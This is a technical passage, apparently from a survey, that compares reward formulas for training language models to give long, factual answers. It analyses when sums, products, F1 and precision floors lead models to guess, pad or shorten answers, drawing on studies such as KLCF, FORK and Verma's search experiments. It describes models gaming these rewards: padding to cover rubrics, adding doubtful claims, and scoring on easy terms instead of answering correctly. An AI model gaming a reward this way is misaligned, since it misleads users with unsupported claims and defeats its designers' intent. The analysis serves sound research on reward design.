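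With the relevance term in place, the logarithm worked more as a designer would expect. Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 and then to 0.1 increased the number of supported claims from 29.0 to 32.8 and 44.2, while precision stayed near 67%. The win rate fell from 54.4% to 51.8% and 45.7%. Chen and colleagues consider the first two settings reasonable but see the last as a return of reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the designer wanted. In these runs, adding detail mainly reduced relevance. The model doesn't seem to have guessed much more, since about 73% of the claims gained in the last step were supported, much the same as before.

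### A sum built on a checklist

Li and colleagues, at Baidu, replaced the count with coverage of a checklist. Their framework, KLCF, adds three main terms with weights that sum to 1:

- **Recall** is the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly.
- **Checklist precision** is the share of the items it addresses that it gets right.
- **Truthfulness** is the average score that a separate model gives to all the claims in the answer. The researchers trained this model to judge claims without searching, which cut the time for computing rewards from 1,056 seconds per training step to 127.

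Smaller terms reward general quality and correct format. Another term penalizes length, starting at 850 tokens (word fragments) and growing to −1 at 2,048.

This sum sets a lower probability threshold for stating claims that are on the checklist than for other claims. Suppose an answer has 30 claims with an average truthfulness of 0.9 and correctly covers eight items on a checklist of 11, which is about the average length. Suppose also that a claim's truthfulness score equals its probability of being true, and that a false attempt at an item contradicts it. With the weights Li and colleagues chose, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, stating a ninth item raises the expected reward if its probability of being true is above about 0.63. A claim that isn't on the list affects only truthfulness, so its probability must be above 0.9. The model isn't given the list, but it can learn what kind of fact tends to be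 on one.

The researchers tried several sets of weights on Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives recall and precision on LongWiki, a set of questions that need long answers, and the win rate against the untrained model on LongFact.

| Weights: recall, checklist precision, truthfulness | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
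| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.695 | 0.490 | 96.4% |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.692 | 0.512 | 95.4% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

The results at both extremes match what the thresholds suggest. Without the truthfulness term, the reward does not penalize claims that are off the checklist, and precision ended slightly below that of the untrained model. With only the truthfulness term, the reward amounts to plain precision with a different verifier, and recall fell by almost half.

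In the table, recall barely moved as long as its weight was at least 1/4, while precision rose by 13 points. Recall fell sharply only when it had no weight. No run tested a weight between 0 and 1/4, so a much smaller weight might have been enough to prevent the drop. On LongFact, recall even improved as the weight on truthfulness rose from 0 to 1/2. This pattern does not seem to fit the steady trade-off that Li and colleagues describe, in which more weight on truthfulness always raises precision and lowers recall. The win rates near 95% are less impressive than they look, because the opponent was a raw pretrained model prompted with ten examples and the judge's criteria included comprehensiveness.

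The same paper also tested a reward close to the sum of precision and a plain count of claims. Starting from a model already trained to reason, Li and colleagues used FActScore as the reward, with and without a term for the number of claims. On LongWiki, the extra term raised recall from 0.472 to 0.616 and lowered precision from 0.647 to 0.568. On LongFact, it raised recall from 0.406 to 0.652 and lowered precision only from 0.780 to 0.757. KLCF did somewhat better than this sum on both measures and both sets, so its checklist seems to help, but a simple count gave much of the benefit. These recall scores stop rising at 32 and 64 supported claims, so they can't show whether the answers continued beyond that.

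KLCF limits excessive length in two ways. Recall can't exceed 1, and going 100 tokens over the limit lowers the reward by 0.083, which is more than the reward for three checklist items. In training, responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700 and then levelled off.

### Earning the easy term

The main argument against sums is that a gain on one term can make up for a loss on the other, so a model will raise whichever term is easier to increase. With the logarithm at λ = 1, an answer with 9 supported claims and 1 unsupported one scores 3.20. An answer with 14 of each scores 3.21, even though half its claims are unsupported.

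Verma (2026) describes such a case in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book. Verma trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward added a score for overlap with the correct answer and a credit for grounding (the answer's words appearing in the retrieved passages), then subtracted penalties for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. At step 500 the model answered 26.8% of the test questions exactly right. By step 1,000 the reward was about 0.50 and grounding was about 88%, but exact answers had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed at around step 1,302, and it collapsed again after Verma doubled the maximum answer length.

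Verma blames the structure of the reward. Each term adds reward regardless of the others, so a model can always score on some mix of the easy terms without answering correctly, and new weights only change which mix is best. The book's remedy is to multiply the extra terms by a factor that depends on correctness. The factor is 0 when the answer has no overlap with the correct one, 0.31 at half overlap and 0.73 at full overlap.

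The evidence for this diagnosis is suggestive at best. The fall of about seven points is no larger than the unresolved gap between two evaluations that Verma reports for one later model, 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma also calculates that establishing a five-point difference would take about 16 training runs per setting, and Chen and colleagues' table does not meet that standard either. In a later comparison, a version without the correctness factor did worse but did not collapse, while a version rewarded only for overlap with the correct answer did collapse.

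Verma's case also differs from sums of precision and detail in that wrong answers could earn grounding credit. In these sums, the logarithm and the count increase only with supported claims, so a false claim never earns credit for detail, and the reward already includes a kind of correctness condition. The weight also matters more here than one would expect from Verma's argument. If λ is 0.1 instead of 1, the half-unsupported answer would need about 545 supported claims to match the answer with nine supported claims out of ten.

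The argument is stronger for relevance. In Chen and colleagues' tests without a relevance term, the model improved on both precision and detail, but its answers became less useful. Adding relevance to the sum with a weight of 0.1 was enough to raise the win rate above 50%. A larger weight on detail then lowered the win rate again, which is the kind of trade-off that critics of sums expect.

Verma grants that a linear sum is easy to reason about and tune, and the Meta and Baidu experiments both produced workable weights after only a few attempts. However, the weights may not carry over to longer answers, and some training methods rescale the terms during training, which changes the effective weights.

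The other advantage is that the signal from one term doesn't depend on the level of the others. Adding a supported claim still raises the reward of a model with very low precision, and removing an error still raises the reward of one that gives very little detail. An all-true reward can give every answer in a group zero, which leaves nothing to learn from, so Luo and colleagues call its signal sparse, though robust. Verma's correctness factor has a similar weakness. On a task so hard that nearly every answer is wrong, the factor stays near zero and the extra terms have no effect. In that case, Verma advises training the model by imitation first, giving partial credit, or beginning with easier questions.

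## Products and harmonic means

In a weighted sum, a gain on one quantity can make up for a loss on the other. Designers can prevent this by multiplying precision by the detail term, or by taking the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the F1 score). An answer that does very badly on either quantity then scores low, however well it does on the other.

For example, with a target count K of 20, the Marta Vellin biography has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.30, while the single sentence "Marta Vellin was a Danish botanist" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.10. The sentence scores slightly higher on the plain average, at 0.550 against 0.525. The biography scores higher on the product, at 0.225 against 0.100, and on F1, at 0.429 against 0.182.

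### The need for a ceiling

The argument for multiplying holds only if both quantities have an upper limit. Precision (P) can't exceed 1, but the number of supported claims (S) can keep growing as the answer gets longer. If the reward is P × S, an answer with 100 claims, 70 of them false, scores 0.3 × 30 = 9, the same as an answer with nine claims, all true. If 31 of the 100 claims were true instead of 30, the mostly false answer would score higher.

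Capping recall at 1 fixes this. With K = 20, the mostly false answer has an F1 of 0.46, and the answer with nine claims, all true, has an F1 of 0.62. The product P × R is 0.30 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second.

The cap matters less for the harmonic mean than for the product, because the harmonic mean is never more than twice the smaller of its two inputs. Without the cap, the harmonic mean of P and S/K is 2S/(T + K), which can't exceed 2P however long the answer gets. Setting K to 1 gives 2S/(T + 1), which is twice the smoothed precision that Chen and colleagues use, so their precision term is already half the harmonic mean of precision and the plain count.

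Even with a ceiling on both quantities, these formulas allow a good deal of trading between precision and recall. An answer with 20 true and 20 false claims has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, while an answer with only ten true claims has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Both get a product of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67. Multiplying prevents a high score on one quantity from making up for near-total failure on the other, but a reader who minds false claims much more than missing ones would still object to this tie.

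### Which claims pay under a product

Take the general product

P^a × S^b

where the exponents a and b set the importance of precision and detail. Since P = S/T, this equals S^(a+b)/T^a. One more claim with probability p raises the numerator by a proportion of about (a + b)p/S, and the denominator by about a/T. The claim therefore pays if

p > aP/(a + b)

For precision times count, where both exponents are 1, the threshold is half the current precision, P. The model gains by adding any claim that is more than half as likely to be true as the average claim already in the answer. If its answers are 90% accurate, it gains by adding claims with a 46% chance of being true, and if they are 40% accurate, claims with a 21% chance. The exact threshold is a little lower for short answers, and for the Vellin biography it is 0.35, while the formula gives 0.375. Squaring the precision raises the threshold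 to two thirds of P, and no choice of exponents can raise it above P.

As with the logarithm, the threshold depends on how accurate the rest of the answer is but not on how long it is. The product of precision and capped recall has the same threshold until the answer reaches K supported claims. After that, recall is constant, so the threshold becomes P.

### Which claims pay under F1

When S is below K, F1 simplifies to

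F1 = 2S/(T + K)

One more claim changes this to (2S + 2p)/(T + K + 1) on average, so the claim pays if

p > F1/2

or, equivalently, if p is greater than S/(T + K). This is the rule for smoothed precision with K as the constant in the denominator. Once S reaches K, F1 is 2P/(1 + P), which rises only with precision, so the threshold jumps to P.

The F-beta score is a weighted version, (1 + β²)PR/(β²P + R), in which a β above 1 gives recall more weight. Below the target, it equals (1 + β²)S/(T + β²K), and the threshold is F-beta/(1 + β²). Raising β has the same effect on the threshold as raising K. For an answer with fewer than 20 supported claims, a β of 2 with a K of 20 gives the same threshold as F1 with a K of 80.

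The rule for F1 is a known result in classification, where a program decides which of many labels to attach to an item. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if the program's probabilities are accurate, it gets the best F1 by attaching every label whose probability is at least half that best F1. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) had already shown that a cut-off on the true probabilities is enough to reach the optimum. Stating a claim corresponds to attaching a label, and K corresponds to the number of labels that really apply, except that K is a convention rather than a number fixed by the data.

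Lipton and colleagues drew two conclusions that also apply to long answers. First, because F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 0.5, so F1 never discourages a claim that is more likely true than false (until the answer reaches K). Second, a program that can't tell good candidates from bad ones gets the best expected F1 by accepting all of them, even if few are correct, which they considered undesirable. In a case study on tagging medical articles with 26,853 possible labels, when the information that predicts a rare label was lost, the optimal rule applied that label frequently.

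Suppose a language model knows little about a subject and has only eight candidate claims, two at each of the probabilities 0.95, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. With K at 20, the threshold for adding a claim after the best six is about 0.17, so the model should also state the two at 0.25. Similarly, the four guesses about Vellin's prizes and family, one of which was correct, raise her biography's F1 from 0.429 to 0.438, although they lower its precision. They would lower precision times the number of correct claims from 4.5 to 4.1.

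The usual pool of 40 candidates, ten at each probability, gives the following scores, calculated from the expected number of supported claims. Bold marks the highest score in each column.

| Claims stated | P × S | Average of P and R, K = 20 | F1, K = 20 | F1, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 0.713 | 0.633 | 0.173 |
| 20 | 14.5 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.283 |
| 26 | 15.4 | **0.885** | **0.870** | 0.317 |
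| 30 | **16.1** | 0.867 | 0.846 | 0.338 |
| 40 | 15.0 | 0.806 | 0.760 | **0.350** |

Precision times count is highest at 30 claims, ten of which are at most 50% likely to be correct. F1 with a K of 20 is highest at about 26 claims, where the answer is expected to reach 20 supported claims. With chance variation, the best stopping point would be slightly earlier, because some answers would already have passed 20. The plain average is also highest at about 26, so in this example the cap determines the length with either formula. With a K of 100, F1 is highest when the answer states every claim.

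If the pool had 20 candidates at each probability instead of ten, a model maximizing F1 with a K of 20 would stop at about 22 claims and leave out 18 that are each 75% likely to be true. Using the same K for every subject therefore encourages the model to guess on subjects it knows little about and to stop too early on those it knows well.

### The plain average compared with F1

For answers below the target, the plain average of precision and recall has a threshold of about PK/(K + T), while F1 has a threshold of PT/(K + T). The table shows approximate thresholds for a precision of 0.7 and a K of 20.

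| Claims already in the answer | Average | P × R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 28 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

The average is hardest on additions to a short answer and becomes more lenient as the answer grows. F1 does the opposite.

This can keep a model giving short answers. Suppose it has one claim at 0.95 and ten at 0.75. The one-claim answer scores 0.499 on average, and adding a second claim lowers this to 0.468. The model would have to add five claims at once to score above 0.499. Training that changes answers gradually might therefore never reach the eleven-claim answer, which scores 0.595. Under F1, each added claim raises the score.

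The difference comes from how many points of precision a point of recall is worth. Under the average, it is always worth one. Under the product it is worth P/R, and under F1 it is worth (P/R)². When recall is half of precision, that is two points under the product and four under F1. F-beta multiplies the F1 ratio by β². These ratios hold however precision and recall are defined, so they also apply to rewards that don't count claims.

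### FORK

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026) reports the most direct comparison of these formulas in training. It starts from a common reward that measures how much of a rubric an answer covers, which tends to encourage padding. The paper's own reward, FORK, combines coverage and precision in an F-beta score.

Recall is the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that the answer meets. Precision takes several steps to measure:

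1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence and drops greetings, headings and transitions.
2. A grader, also a language model, matches each criterion to the sentences that help to meet it. Each criterion has one credit, which its sentences share equally, so four sentences that make the same point get a quarter each.
3. The grader sets a threshold for the answer, and a sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches that threshold.
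4. Separately, the grader judges whether each sentence is factually correct. A single error makes the whole sentence incorrect.

Precision is then the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, so a true sentence that adds nothing lowers it.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts with group-relative training and 16 answers per prompt. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B graded answers during training, and GPT-5.4 graded the final answers. The win rates below are against the untrained model. HealthBench is a separate medical benchmark. Length is measured in characters.

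| Reward | Recall | Precision | F1 | Win rate | Length | HealthBench win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 26.3 | – | 2,432 | – |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 26.4 | 3.1 | 9,195 | 7.1 |
| Coverage, new criteria added at each step | 38.7 | 26.8 | 28.8 | 10.6 | 8,736 | 22.1 |
| Coverage, criteria for necessity and correctness added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 4.3 | 8,457 | 18.5 |
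| Coverage, more weight on "must not contain" criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 25.7 | 8.5 | 9,106 | 6.3 |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 31.3 | 65.4 | 3,584 | 71.6 |
| F1, grader judges necessity directly | 33.8 | 47.7 | 36.9 | 44.0 | 4,312 | 63.4 |
| F1, precision criteria written before training | 38.0 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 20.7 | 6,748 | 32.6 |
| F1, precision criteria written at each step | 36.8 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 14.3 | 6,699 | 14.0 |
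| FORK with β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 37.5 | 68.0 | 3,533 | 74.1 |

(The F1 column averages the scores of individual answers, which is why it is lower than the harmonic mean of the two columns before it.)

Compared with plain rubric coverage, FORK lowered recall by about three points but more than doubled precision, with answers well under half as long. The two extra criteria for necessity and correctness had almost no effect when they were simply added to a weighted sum, because a long rubric dilutes them. The F-score instead includes precision as a separate term.

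FORK mainly avoided the loss of accuracy that coverage rewards cause, but did not make the model more accurate than it was before training. GPT-5.4 also rated answers from 1 to 7, and FORK's scored 4.81 for factual correctness, against 4.90 for the untrained model and 3.77 for plain coverage. FORK's answers were rated more complete than the untrained model's (5.73 against 4.83) and safer (6.06 against 5.46), but less concise.

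The four rows with an F1 reward differ only in how they measure precision, yet their win rates range from 14.3% to 68.0%. A better way of identifying necessary sentences can evidently matter more than the choice between a sum and a harmonic mean. To check their method, Ryu and colleagues deleted sentences from 40 answers, starting with those it had marked as unnecessary. Rubric recall hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. However, the training grader's verdicts on necessity correlated at only 0.53 with the majority verdict of three frontier models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness.

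The gains were smaller on science prompts. FORK with a β of 1.25 had a precision of 45.1, compared with 33.5 for plain coverage, and a win rate of 61.5%, compared with 38.6%. Its recall was lower, at 30.4 compared with 31.4.

The researchers then kept their measure of precision and changed only how they combined it with recall, again on the medical prompts. The last column shows how many precision points one point of recall is worth at the start of training, calculated from the untrained model's scores.

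| Formula | Recall | Precision | F1 | Worth of a recall point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 26.2 | 55.3 | 32.8 | 1 |
| F1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 37.5 | 4.3 |
| F1.25 | 35.8 | 49.0 | 38.6 | 6.6 |
| F2 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 36.7 | 17 |

The results mostly match the last column. With the average, the model gained 8.7 points of precision but only 3.6 points of recall, as expected from a formula that discourages additions when recall is low. Ryu and colleagues explain that high precision made up for low recall during training, which is the usual complaint about sums. Precision fell steadily as the weight on recall rose.

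F2 is the exception, since it should have produced the highest recall but ended slightly below F1.25. Plain coverage, which puts no weight on precision, reached only 35.7, so a recall of about 36 may be close to the most this model could achieve with a fixed rubric, and putting more weight on recall beyond that point would only lower its precision. However, the differences between neighbouring rows are fairly small, and the comparison doesn't include the spread across repeated runs. It also leaves out weighted averages. An average that weighted recall four times as much as precision might have done as well as F1.

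### How far the thresholds carry over to sentences

The result on the relative worth of recall and precision applies exactly to FORK, but the F1/2 threshold does not, because it depends on every supported claim adding 1/K to recall. In FORK, one sentence can meet several criteria, and a correct sentence can meet none.

Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.25, and that a new sentence would add 0.05 to recall if it is correct and necessary. Adding it raises the expected F1 score if the chance of that is above about 0.10, and the expected average if the chance is above about 0.24. A sentence that meets no new criterion usually lowers the score under both formulas, even if it is certainly true. FORK can therefore encourage even very doubtful sentences on the topics in the rubric while discouraging safe ones on other topics.

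A sentence's credit also depends on the other sentences in the answer. If a new sentence repeats an earlier point, the two share the credit for it, which can push the earlier sentence below the threshold for necessity. This doesn't happen with the claim-counting formulas, where a supported claim stays supported whatever else the answer contains.

### F1 for clinical notes

In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) used ten times F1 as the reward for a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o extracts the claims in the conversation. Recall is the share of these claims that the note conveys, and precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports. Nobody has to choose a K, because recall is measured against the claims in the conversation.

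Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised its precision from 0.844 to 0.899 and its recall from 0.646 to 0.692. On ACI-Bench, a set of conversations from another source, precision rose from 0.886 to 0.908 and recall from 0.652 to 0.697.

At these scores, F1's threshold would be about 0.37, which is far below the notes' precision and could let in more doubtful claims. Precision still rose, probably because the model had just read the conversation it was describing. Few claims are uncertain in that situation, so a low threshold admits few errors. F1 therefore seems safer for summarizing a given text than for answering from memory.

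The gains may be smaller than they look, since the same program provided the reward and the scores. Jhaveri and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare the notes. The abstract reports a higher preference for the trained model on factuality, but in the detailed results GPT-5 preferred the two models about equally. It preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity, and counted fewer hallucinations in them.

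### An early use of F1@K

F1@K was used in factuality training before group-relative methods became common. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) used it, with a K of 100, only to label answers and not as a direct reward. An answer was labelled desirable if its F1@100 was above the model's own average, and undesirable otherwise. Training then made desirable answers more likely, and an additional objective did the same for individual sentences.

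The reported F1@100 of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model rose by 40% in relative terms, to 86.5, with a precision of 79.6. Those two averages imply a recall of about 0.95, or about 95 supported facts per answer. Such high recall is expected with K at 100, because until an answer is very long, a further claim needs only a low chance of being true to raise the expected score. In an answer with 50 claims, 40 of them supported, that chance is about 27%.

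Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce this gain when they retrained the model. The released model scored 2.7 points of F1@100 above its starting point, but their retrained version scored 2.6 points below it. They had left out the general-purpose training data that the original mixed in, and the original paper's version without that data had not improved either. They conclude that the gain depended on the data mixture and not on the objective alone.

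Amatya and colleagues also show that F1@K can penalize answers that are precise but contain little information. The FAITH model's near-empty biographies had the highest precision in the comparison, but a recall of 0.019 and the lowest F1@K. However, changing the collection of models used to determine K moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

### Sums against products on other tasks

Further comparisons of adding and multiplying involve rewards for qualities other than factuality, so they are only indirect evidence about it. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model to give good answers that also differ from one another. Their method, DARLING, multiplies an answer's quality score by the share of the other sampled answers that differ from it in meaning. They multiply the two scores because the scales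 differ, and adding them could lead the model to concentrate on one.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested a sum, after putting the quality and diversity scores on a common scale. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, the product had a win rate of 55.2% and the sum 53.2%. The sum was ahead on creative writing prompts, by 69.2% to 68.8%, and on hard prompts, by 32.7% to 31.1%. On a test of novelty, the product produced 5.49 distinct answers per prompt and the sum 5.23, while training on quality alone produced only 2.08. So adding a diversity term had a large effect, but the way of combining the terms had hardly any. They prefer the product mainly because it is simpler, with no scales to match or weights to tune. However, neither factor in a product may be negative, because multiplying a negative quality score by a higher diversity score makes the reward worse.

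*Self-Harmony* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a harmonic mean to train models on problems without known answers. The model attempts a problem several times, rewords it and attempts the new version several times. Training then treats the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its shares in the two sets of attempts as correct. Suppose one answer appears in 70% of attempts at the original and 10% of attempts at the reworded version, while another appears in 35% of each. Adding the shares would select the first answer, by 80 to 70. The harmonic mean selects the second, by 35 to 17.5. The rationale is that a correct answer should stay the same when the problem is reworded.

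On a mathematics test, one model gave 78.5% correct answers with the harmonic mean and 77.3% with majority voting. A larger model gave 79.8% and 79.0%. For majority voting, each wording of a problem used its own most frequent answer. The differences are small, and the comparison did not include a sum of the two shares.

Elsewhere in their reward, the same researchers multiply the credit for a good rewrite by 1 if the answer matches the selected one and by 0 if it doesn't. Like Verma's correctness factor, this prevents wrong answers from earning partial credit. That problem doesn't arise when the detail term counts only supported claims.

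### Between a sum and a product

Another way to keep a high score on one quantity from hiding a low score on the other is to transform each score before adding. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed the idea from economics, where each further unit of a good usually adds less satisfaction than the one before. Such a transformation is called concave. A standard family is

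u(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

which becomes the logarithm of x when γ is 1. A larger γ makes the credit for further improvement fall faster.

Most of the formulas in this section come from applying this family to precision and recall. If γ is 0, u(P) + u(R) is a plain sum. If γ is 1, it is log P + log R, the logarithm of P × R, which ranks answers exactly as the product does. If γ is 2, it is 2 − 1/P − 1/R, which ranks them as F1 does. For any γ, a point of recall is worth (P/R)^γ points of precision. A designer who finds the sum too lenient and the product too strict can choose a γ between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, which amounts to adding the square roots of P and R. The reward in Chen and colleagues' experiments is a partial version, since it takes the logarithm of the count but leaves precision as it is.

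Two rewards that rank answers the same way can still train a model differently, because training averages the scores of many answers. The logarithm of a score near zero is a very large negative number, so one terrible answer can outweigh many good ones. Maura-Rivero and colleagues avoid this by using the concave curve only above a chosen acceptable level. Below that level, the penalty grows linearly at a chosen slope.

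They tested it on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and transformed only the harmlessness reward. The judge preferred the new model's answers to those of a model trained on a plain sum in 75% of the cases that were not ties for harmlessness, and in 52% for helpfulness. The plain-sum model often avoided the question and added disclaimers and smiley faces.

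The concave curve contributed little. When the researchers removed it and kept the steeper penalty for scores below an acceptable level, the model still won 65% of the harmlessness comparisons, and its helpfulness win rate rose to 60%. When they kept the curve and removed the penalty, the helpfulness win rate dropped to 7% because the model dodged questions. The penalty mattered most in this experiment, and it resembles a soft floor more than a product.

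### When one factor is close to zero

When one factor is near zero, improving the other hardly changes the reward, a weakness that products share with Verma's correctness factor. If an answer has one true claim and four false ones, and K is 20, its precision is 0.2 and its recall is 0.05. Deleting two of the false claims raises the plain average from 0.125 to 0.192, but the product only from 0.010 to 0.017 and F1 from 0.080 to 0.087. Adding a true claim instead would raise F1 to 0.154. F1 therefore rewards a model that gives short, inaccurate answers much more for adding true claims than for removing false ones.

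If no claim in an answer has support, the product and F1 are both zero, however many claims it makes. A plain average of precision and recall is also zero, because both terms are zero. When this is true of every answer in a group, the model learns nothing from that question. Only a penalty that counts unsupported claims would distinguish an answer with one from an answer with thirty.

In one version of their reward, Jhaveri and colleagues deliberately widened the zero region by giving zero to any note with an F1 below 0.6. Training with this rule reached nearly the same results in two passes through the data as training without it did in three, with F1 scores of 0.780 and 0.782. They sampled only three notes per conversation, so the model learned nothing from a conversation if all three scored zero. This was probably rare, because the untrained model's average F1 was already 0.73, but with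 a weaker model or a harder task the same rule could remove most of the training signal.

Designers can soften the effect by adding a small constant e to each factor. But the product then becomes

(P + e)(R + e) = PR + e(P + R) + e²

which contains a weighted sum of precision and recall. The constant restores a signal when one factor is zero, and with it some of the compensation that multiplying was meant to prevent.

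## Precision floors and all-true rewards

Under a sum or a product, extra detail can make up for some loss of precision. To prevent this below a certain level of precision, a designer can set a floor there and reward detail only in answers that reach it.

With a hard floor, the reward is the detail term if precision P is at least τ, and 0 otherwise. A soft floor multiplies the detail term by a factor that rises gradually from near 0 to near 1 as P passes τ. One such factor is the sigmoid

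g(P) = 1/(1 + e^((τ − P)/w))

where a smaller width w makes the rise steeper. An all-true reward is 1 if the verifier finds nothing wrong with any claim, and 0 otherwise, so in its basic form it has no detail term.

The table shows the scores of three answers about Marta Vellin. The detail term is capped recall with a target of 20 claims, τ is 0.8 and w is 0.05.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | Hard floor | Soft floor | All-true |
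|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full biography | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Biography without the claim about Leiden | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0 |
| "Marta Vellin was a Danish botanist." | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

Cutting one unsupported claim raises the biography's score under the hard floor from zero to the highest score. The all-true reward still gives it zero because the search found no evidence for the claim about the field guide.

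### Gates in earlier rewards

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open chat models, describes a gate of this kind for safety. Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. The reward was the safety score if the prompt might draw out an unsafe answer or if the answer scored below 0.15 on safety, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored that low. Many unsafe answers to ordinary prompts could therefore still earn credit for helpfulness.

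Under Meta's rule, a failing answer got its safety score instead of zero, so training could still favour a slightly unsafe answer over a very unsafe one. Some later designs treat all failing answers alike. *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains models that search the web, gives every unsafe answer the same negative score and every safe one its helpfulness score. *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026) gives a dialogue system zero reward if any critical safety score is below a threshold such as 0.8.

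Gates on factual accuracy are often softer. *LazyMem* (2026) trains a model to build an AI agent's memory from past messages. A judge grades the content kept from each message as unfaithful, partly faithful or fully faithful to its source. Unfaithful content earns nothing, however useful it looks. Other content earns the sum of its faithfulness and usefulness scores, so partly faithful content passes the gate but earns less. The reward averages these scores over the messages, so unfaithful content from one message doesn't cancel the credit for the others.

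Verma recommends an even softer correctness factor for search-based question answering. Its sigmoid rises only from 0.50 to 0.73, so the factor is almost proportional to an answer's overlap with the correct one. This makes it closer to a product than to a floor.

### Spending the slack above a hard floor

An answer's slack is S − τT, the number of supported claims it has beyond what the floor requires. Adding a claim that has probability p of being true changes the expected slack by p − τ. With τ at 0.8, a claim that is certain to be true raises it by 0.2, and a claim with a 50% chance lowers it by 0.3. While an answer has slack to spare, adding any claim with some chance of being true raises the expected number of supported claims, so the inclusion threshold is close to zero.

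In the pool of 40 candidate claims, the first 20 should include 17 true ones, one more than the 0.80 floor requires. That margin lets the model add three claims that each have a 50% chance of being true, giving 23 claims with an expected precision of 0.804. If the model also adds ten filler claims that are certain to be true, the margin grows from one to three, which is enough to include all ten of the 50% claims. The answer then has 40 claims and an expected precision of exactly 0.80.

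These figures treat the floor as a limit on expected precision, which is roughly right when designers enforce it on average precision with an adjustable penalty. When the floor applies to each answer separately, an answer can pass or fail by chance. The 20-claim answer reaches 0.8 about 84% of the time, but the 23-claim answer only about 52%. If the reward for passing is S, the average reward is 14.7 for 20 claims and 10.3 for 23, so the model does better to keep the slack as a safety margin. Filler still raises the average reward, because ten filler claims increase the 20-claim answer's chance of passing to 98%.

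Guessing raises the average reward when the model's precision is well above the floor. Suppose a model has 20 claims that are each 95% likely to be correct, and any further claim has a 50% chance. Its average reward is 19.0 if it stops at 20 claims and 19.8 if it adds five guesses. A hard floor on each answer therefore encourages guessing mainly on subjects the model knows well, where readers have the most reason to trust it.

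### Getting over the floor

All answers below a hard precision floor get the same reward, so raising precision from 0.4 to 0.7 doesn't increase the reward when the floor τ is 0.8. If every answer in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that question. With eight answers per group, this happens 66% of the time if each answer has a 5% chance of passing, and 92% of the time if each has a 1% chance.

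The answers that do pass are likely to be short. Suppose each claim has a 60% chance of being true.

| Claims in the answer | Chance of reaching 0.8 | Average reward if passing pays S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 34% | 1.43 |
| 10 | 17% | 1.39 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.84 |

A model that writes 20 claims can raise its chance of passing more than sixfold by writing only five, without learning anything new. Rewarding S limits how far the model shortens its answers, because a five-claim answer then gets a higher average reward than a single claim. If every passing answer gets the same reward, a single claim is best.

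*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, reverses the gate to protect the model's ability to do the task. It scales the penalty for false claims by a sigmoid of the task reward, so the penalty is weak while the model does the task badly and approaches full strength once it does the task well. Early in training, this should reduce the pressure to cut claims, but it also means that errors in poor answers are penalized only weakly.

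A soft floor also gives some signal below τ. If the detail term is S, its inclusion threshold has the same form as that of the product P^a × S, which is aP/(a + 1), but a now depends on precision:

a = P(1 − g)/w

| Precision of the rest of the answer | a | Lowest p at which a claim pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 11.8 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 12.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 2.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

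When an answer's precision is below the floor, a claim needs almost as high a probability of being true to raise the score as it does under plain precision. When precision is well above the floor, the required probability falls, so a very accurate answer can gain from adding a claim that is more likely false than true. In the pool, the highest-scoring answer has 20 claims and includes none of those with a 50% chance of being true.

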